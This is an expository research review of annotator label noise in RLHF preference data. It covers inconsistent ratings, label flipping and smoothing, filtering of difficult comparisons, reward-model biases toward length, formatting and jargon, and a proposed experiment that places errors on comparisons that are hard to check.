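People may contradict themselves because they had no settled preference to report. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) divides doubtful labels into three kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one. A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artifact results from a problem with the task, such as a misunderstood question.

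Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot responses from 1 to 100, where the same person had rated an identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points differently. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified 57% of the cases as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artifacts, and only one case as a real but unsettled opinion.

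These are shares of the cases the researchers had selected for inconsistency, not of all labels, and they classified those cases by their own judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown how common such labels are and how much they affect trained models.

Non-attitudes should do little harm to a reward model, because when annotators choose randomly between two greetings, the reward gap stays close to zero, which is correct. Constructed preferences could do more harm, because the same confident tone or neat formatting may stand out to many annotators.

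Inconsistent answers can also lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, the less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Without gold labels, the data can't show which verdicts were better.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some items and rewording others, then giving less weight to answers that change. These checks would detect an annotator whose opinion of a greeting keeps changing, but not one who misses the same booking bug every time.

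## Reward models trained on flipped, filtered and softened labels

Researchers can't tell from a dataset's labels which annotators were right, but they can change some of the labels, retrain the reward model and measure the difference. They have flipped labels that looked wrong, flipped others at random and left out comparisons that were difficult for the model. These experiments show how errors affect reward models, although most of the errors differ from those annotators make when a response has hidden flaws.

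### Preference strength

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for wrong labels in Anthropic's HH dataset, which contains about 170,000 comparisons. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders. They defined the preference strength of a comparison as the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's reward, averaged over the ten models. A negative strength means that the models, on average, score the rejected response higher.

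About a quarter of the training comparisons had negative strength, even though the reward models had trained on those labels. In one, with a strength of −5.86, the annotator had rejected a paragraph of sensible advice on studying for a test. A comparison between two almost identical questions about a running routine had a strength of 0.0027. Another, in which the annotator had chosen a refusal to reveal a singer's home address over a response that gave an address, had a strength of 9.16.

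The researchers then sorted the training data by strength, divided it into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The reward models trained on the two lowest tenths ranked validation comparisons worse than chance, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. When they flipped the labels in the two lowest tenths and trained again, accuracy improved.

The same thing would happen even if none of the labels were mistakes. Suppose three-quarters of annotators prefer long answers and a quarter prefer short ones. The ten reward models learn to favour long answers, so comparisons where the annotator chose the short answer get negative strength. A reward model trained only on those comparisons learns to favour short answers and gets about three-quarters of the validation labels wrong. Flipping the training labels raises its accuracy because they then match the majority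 preference in the validation set.

GPT-4's verdicts provide a partly independent check. GPT-4 agreed with only 16.4% of the human labels on the 500 validation comparisons with the lowest strength, 54.4% where strength was near zero, and 95.6% on the 500 with the highest strength. Many of the lowest-strength labels are therefore probably mistakes, or at least unusual choices. But GPT-4 can also miss hidden flaws, and its agreement with the reward models may partly reflect a shared bias toward certain kinds of answer.

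Flipping labels can make the data worse when most annotators miss a flaw. In the earlier example of 100 annotators and the booking programs, the 30 correct labels get negative strength, and flipping them makes all 100 labels wrong.

Label smoothing is a gentler correction. It gives a small weight α to the choice that the annotator did not make:

loss = −(1 − α) log σ(g) − α log σ(−g),

where g is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. This equals the average loss if each label flipped at random with probability α, so smoothing has the same effect on the fitted reward gaps as a small amount of uniform error. If every annotator chooses the same response and α is 0.1, the best gap is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Without smoothing, no finite gap is best, because widening it always lowers the loss a little.

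One of Wang and colleagues' methods smooths only the labels with negative strength. For the booking programs, an α of 0.1 would reduce the weight of the 30 correct labels to 27 and move the reward gap from −0.85 to −0.99. This still makes the gap worse, but by much less than flipping would.

These corrections appear to help on some test labels but not on others. The uncorrected reward model scored higher than the corrected ones on the original validation labels, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting to noise. The corrected models did better, and fluctuated less during training, on labels from GPT-4 and on comparisons where GPT-4 and the annotators agreed. Language models trained with the corrected reward models also gave less harmful responses according to GPT-4, with a smaller improvement in helpfulness.

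### Surface patterns in the clearest comparisons

The reward model trained on the strongest tenth of comparisons did not have the highest accuracy, even though the annotator, the ten reward models and usually GPT-4 all agree about those comparisons. Its training loss quickly fell to almost zero while its validation loss rose. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had learned surface patterns. Soft labels, their name for smoothed ones, kept the training loss from collapsing and greatly improved accuracy.

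This result counts against the theory that reward models learn surface features because annotators miss flaws. Annotators can see without special knowledge or much time that an assistant should not publish a singer's address. The label is correct, but a reward model can predict it from the word "No" without learning anything about privacy, so it can learn surface features even from easy comparisons.

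The Bradley–Terry loss may explain this. Its gradient widens a reward gap g in proportion to 1 − σ(g), which is 0.5 when the responses have equal scores but only 0.007 when the chosen response is 5 points ahead. Once a simple cue has produced a gap that large, training does little to replace it with a better one. With smoothing at α = 0.1, the gradient reverses at a gap of 2.20, so training narrows larger gaps. A cue that varies greatly between comparisons, such as a difference in length, then makes some gaps too large, and the reward model can reduce its loss by using other features as well.

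The result has two weaknesses. Wang and colleagues inferred that there were surface patterns from the loss curves and the effect of soft labels, but did not identify them. They also used ten reward models to select the strongest comparisons. If errors on hard comparisons elsewhere in the dataset had taught these models to reward length, comparisons between a very long chosen response and a very short rejected one would tend to be in the top tenth. The strongest comparisons could then contain surface patterns partly because of errors on other comparisons.

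Soft labels also wouldn't remove a reward model's preference for polish if it came from annotators missing flaws. If 44% of annotators pick the better of two programs, smoothing with α = 0.1 raises the share to 45.2%, so the reward model would still score the worse program higher. Smoothing can reduce overreliance on a cue in correct labels, but it can't reverse the majority preference.

### Flipping labels at random

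In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped randomly chosen labels in four datasets: HH, SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback (ranked by AI) and votes from Chatbot Arena. They used models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters and report that performance barely changed until 30% to 40% of labels were flipped. With 30% flipped, the reward models kept 78.9% to 95.4% of their best accuracy.

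Those percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. Suppose a reward model's best accuracy is 70%. Keeping 78.9% of that leaves 55.2%, so the model has lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 95.4%, the top of the range, leaves 66.8%, a loss of about a sixth of that advantage. The 78.9% figure came from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on HH, and most of the others were above 90%.

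As the share of flipped labels rose, the reward models became much less confident, even where they kept most of their accuracy. The probability they gave to the better response moved towards 0.5, as the earlier formula for uniform error predicts. Flipping 30% of labels shrinks every majority's distance from one half to 40% of its original size. A 95% majority becomes 68%, and the reward gap falls from 2.94 to 0.75, but the same response still has the higher reward.

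A smaller majority takes more labels to detect. If its distance from one half falls to 40% of its original value, the number of labels needed rises by a factor of 1/0.4², or about six. Large datasets may have more labels than they need. Shen and colleagues found that training on a tenth of a dataset often gave scores similar to those from the full dataset on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, so losing five-sixths of the information may do little damage.

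Random errors even improved the reward models' calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of labels reduced calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086. The reward models had been overconfident, and the flips corrected this much as label smoothing does.

Reward models lost confidence fastest on HH and Chatbot Arena. Shen and colleagues suggest that HH may have contained more wrong labels to begin with, but they also found that its paired responses were much more similar than UltraFeedback's. Similar responses would have smaller reward gaps, which would also approach zero sooner when labels are flipped, so a rapid loss of confidence doesn't show that annotators made many mistakes.

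Errors concentrated on hard comparisons could do much more harm than random flips at the same overall rate. In the earlier calculation with correctness and polish, random flips shrank both weights, while missed flaws gave polish more weight than correctness. A dataset that remains usable with 30% of its labels flipped at random may become unusable with far fewer errors if they all favour tidy code.

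### Errors on close comparisons

Sun and colleagues tested label errors that become more likely as the quality gap between two responses narrows. They used an existing reward model with good results as the "golden" judge of quality, and also used it to label the training data. They sampled the labels by the Boltzmann rule, so most errors occurred on pairs with similar scores. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 lowered the overall error rate from 38% to 5%.

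The researchers compared Bradley–Terry reward models with a simpler alternative, a classifier that predicts separately for each response whether annotators chose or rejected it. The log-odds of "chosen" are the response's score. To test the scores, the researchers generated 500 responses to each new prompt, selected the highest-scoring one, and rated it with the golden judge.

The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as the error rate rose. This is surprising because the simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. A reward model can therefore do worse than an alternative even when its assumption about annotators is correct, presumably because it has limited data and does not fit the labels perfectly.

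The simulation leaves out hidden flaws. If β is 0.5 and one response is 3 points better, the simulated annotator picks it 82% of the time, and no setting makes her pick it less than half the time. She also has no preference for polish that could sway her when she is unsure. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether classifiers would still do better when most annotators miss a serious bug. In that case, a classifier trained on their choices would also learn that tidy programs usually win.

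Sun and colleagues also tried comparing responses to different prompts, which usually differ more in quality than two responses to the same prompt. These comparisons produced better reward models. The advantage was largest when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality, a case in which reward models often learned almost nothing useful from same-prompt comparisons. Two randomly generated responses to the same prompt were nearly as close in quality as the pairs that the researchers had deliberately made similar.

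This suggests that many ordinary comparisons are near-ties that add little information, but choosing comparisons with a larger quality gap would not expose hidden flaws. An annotator who compares the tidy booking program with a mediocre birthday greeting still misses the wrong end time. She may be even less likely to find it, because she can't run the same input through both responses and notice that the outputs differ.

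### Comparisons that are difficult for the model

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether difficult comparisons harm training with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. To measure difficulty, they split a dataset in half, trained on one half and calculated the loss on the other, then averaged the results over three random splits. By this measure, a comparison is difficult if models trained on other comparisons fail to predict its label.

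The measure is fairly stable. Different training runs learned comparisons in a similar order and generally learned those with a high loss last. Across four models trained on UltraFeedback, including the difficult comparisons lowered the average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by 9.4%. A reward model judged the wins, so some of this difference may reflect its biases.

Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult comparisons exceed the model's capacity. They tested three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on a smaller dataset and found that the 3-billion-parameter model did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, while the 14-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 81%. In one experiment, flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of comparisons did not prevent the drop in performance, so they conclude that wrong labels are not the main problem.

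The flipping test makes it unlikely that most of the labels in the hardest group are wrong, but a large minority still could be. Flipping the whole group would help only if most of its labels were wrong. If annotators had mislabeled 40% of the group because they missed flaws, flipping every label would make 60% wrong.

What is hard for the model also differs from what is hard for an annotator. One comparison near the limit of what Mistral 7B could learn involves the sum 62,944,725 + 438,869,736,559,012, which a person with a calculator can check in seconds. Another involves translating a Japanese sentence into Filipino, which is easy to judge for someone who knows both languages and almost impossible for most other people. Some of the hardest comparisons simply had bad labels, such as one that favoured a rambling, excited reply over a correct "Yes".

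The booking programs show how the two kinds of difficulty can differ. Suppose a reward model has learned from similar comparisons to give the tidy program a 70% chance of winning. Its loss is then 0.36 on a label that favours the tidy program and 1.20 on one that favours the correct program. Measured by loss, the correct label is more difficult, so a filter that removes difficult comparisons would tend to keep the annotators' mistakes and discard the labels of those who found the bug.

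The 9.4% drop therefore doesn't measure the harm from difficult human judgements, especially since UltraFeedback's rankings came from AI. But it does raise a problem that better annotation alone would not solve. If a model can't tell a correct proof from one with a subtle gap, a correct label may teach it little, or may encourage it to rely on some other difference between them.

Filtering can also weaken skills that developers want. Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback and trains on it in order of difficulty. It raised Mistral 7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following general instructions, from 12.5% with ordinary training to 28.9%. Flipping labels that a reward model rejected raised it only to 13.1%, and smoothing all labels to 12.7%. But Selective DPO lowered Mistral's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 30.4% to 14.5%. Gao and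 colleagues attribute the drop partly to the missing mathematics data and partly to answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%.

### Length and formatting in finished reward models

Trained reward models favor surface features, and the best-known example is length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of how length correlates with reward in RLHF, for the finding that reward models often score long responses highly regardless of how helpful they are. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the same study also found that the responses annotators choose tend to be longer than the ones they reject, which can teach reward models to treat length as a sign of quality.

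The labels themselves favour length only modestly. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which a language model picked responses according to a rule that favoured length. Its choices matched 57.1% of human labels in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A Bradley–Terry model given no other information about the responses would turn a 57% majority into a reward gap of about 0.3. That gap could arise because annotators want detail, because longer answers are better, or because annotators judge by length instead of checking the answers.

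Attempts to remove the preference for length show that annotators have good reasons for some of it. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that Bu and colleagues tested in 2025. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also reduced overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. The failures on prompts that call for a long answer are better evidence of overcorrection than the drop in overall accuracy. Accuracy here means agreement with the annotators, so if they had chosen long answers without checking them, correcting that mistake would lower it too.

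Response length can also increase without any human preference labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study that trained models with written lists of criteria. About 90% of the weight was on things a response should include, and longer responses met more of those criteria. An increase in length after training is therefore not in itself a sign that annotators missed errors.

Comparing reward models with people on controlled pairs is more informative. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) changed one feature of a response at a time and recorded which version reward models and AI judges preferred. The models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. Those figures alone don't show an error, since people may like structure too. But for vagueness and jargon, the models' preferences differed from people's on more than half of the pairs, which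 is worse than chance if each pair had one human verdict.

People in that experiment did not share the models' preference for vagueness and jargon, so human taste probably doesn't explain it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* traces the biases to features that occur at different rates in chosen and rejected training responses. Training on counterexamples helped somewhat, reducing the average disagreement with people by 6.9%. The original annotators might have favoured jargon because they couldn't check the technical claims around it, or the chosen responses might have contained more jargon because they were about more technical subjects.

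Simple features can also predict annotators' choices without showing that those choices are wrong. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models to predict the choices in HH. From the text alone, none had an AUROC above 0.74. Adding measures of length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt raised the best AUROC to 0.84, although each feature alone had only a weak effect. Annotators have good reasons to reject a toxic answer or to prefer a refusal when the request is dangerous.

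A test needs gold labels to show that a reward model favours appearance over correctness. NVIDIA's reward model trained on code comparisons, for example, did barely better than guessing when the wrong answer was longer or more formatted. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a similar test for length, in which a reward model chooses between a concise correct answer to a GSM8K problem and a wrong one. The aim is to stop extra words from making a wrong answer win, not to make the reward model ignore length altogether. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) applies the idea to pictures, pairing accurate captions with ones that give the wrong colour or number of objects but are longer, more formatted or more positive.

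Both tests have clear right answers, but the mistakes are easy for a person to check. A reward model that fails them is faulty, but the fault doesn't necessarily come from annotators who couldn't find the errors. The model may have learned to score longer answers higher in ordinary chat, where people wanted detail, and then done the same in mathematics.

There is less evidence on whether reward models learn to favor a confident tone. In the earlier experiments, crowdworkers reported fewer errors in assertive text, but a reward model won't necessarily learn the same tendency from their comparisons. *BiasReducer* (2026) defines confidence bias as a preference for assertive language even when the confidence doesn't reflect correctness, and treats a preference related to cautious language as a separate bias. It also describes a benchmark of 1,000 pairs in which people preferred a response over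 one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The benchmark excludes code and treats human choices as correct, so it tests whether a reward model agrees with people when they prefer the plainer response, but not whether those people were right.

Removing one surface feature may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several related features, so correcting for one shifts training pressure to the others. Under the detection model, this could happen with hidden flaws because, if annotators can't see which program is correct, a reward model that no longer uses length can still predict their choices from comments, headings or a confident explanation.

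### Putting errors only where checking is hard

Wang, Shen, Sun, Gao and their colleagues did not add errors only to comparisons that people find hard to check. An experiment that did so could use pairs of programs in which one passes a thorough test suite and the other fails. Annotators with a time limit would first judge a sample of the pairs, to show which kinds of bug they tend to miss. The researchers would then create several training sets from the gold labels, each with the same number of errors but in different places.

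Suppose half the comparisons are easy and half are hard, and the flawed program is tidier in half of each group. There are at least three ways to make 20% of all labels wrong. One is to flip 20% of labels everywhere. Another is to flip 40% of the hard ones, whichever program is tidier. The last is to flip 80% of the labels on hard comparisons in which the flawed program is tidier, and no others. If a Bradley–Terry model could fit each group separately, the correct program would have these reward leads:

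| Labels flipped | Easy comparisons | Hard, correct program tidier | Hard, flawed program tidier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all labels | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 40% of hard labels | No finite limit | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 80% of hard labels where the flawed program is tidier | No finite limit | No finite limit | −1.39 |

A real reward model would not fit the groups separately, and the main result would be how its scores differ from the table. In the last row, it might learn from the easy comparisons that correctness matters and still score the correct program higher on the hard ones. It might instead learn to reward tidiness and make mistakes on easy comparisons too. The researchers would need to test it on new programs with gold labels and report each group separately, because an average could hide a reversal in a quarter of the data. Repeating the experiment with larger models would show whether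 the ability to recognise the hidden bugs changes the outcome.

A second version could separate annotators' tastes from the flaws they miss by having them label the same comparisons twice. They would first label under normal conditions, then see an input on which one program fails, along with the correct output, and could change their choice. A separate reward model would train on each set of labels. If the first model gave much more weight to comments and formatting than the second, the difference would be due mainly to missed flaws. Any preference for comments that remained in the second model would have to come from annotators' tastes or from shortcuts in training. A control group that labelled everything twice without the extra information would show how many choices change for other reasons.

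The second version would cost more because it needs people to label every training comparison. Sun and colleagues used between 5,000 and 40,000 simulated labels. At ten minutes each, 5,000 human labels would take about 830 hours, not counting the second round and the control group. The first version needs people only for the sample used to measure difficulty, and a program can flip the rest.
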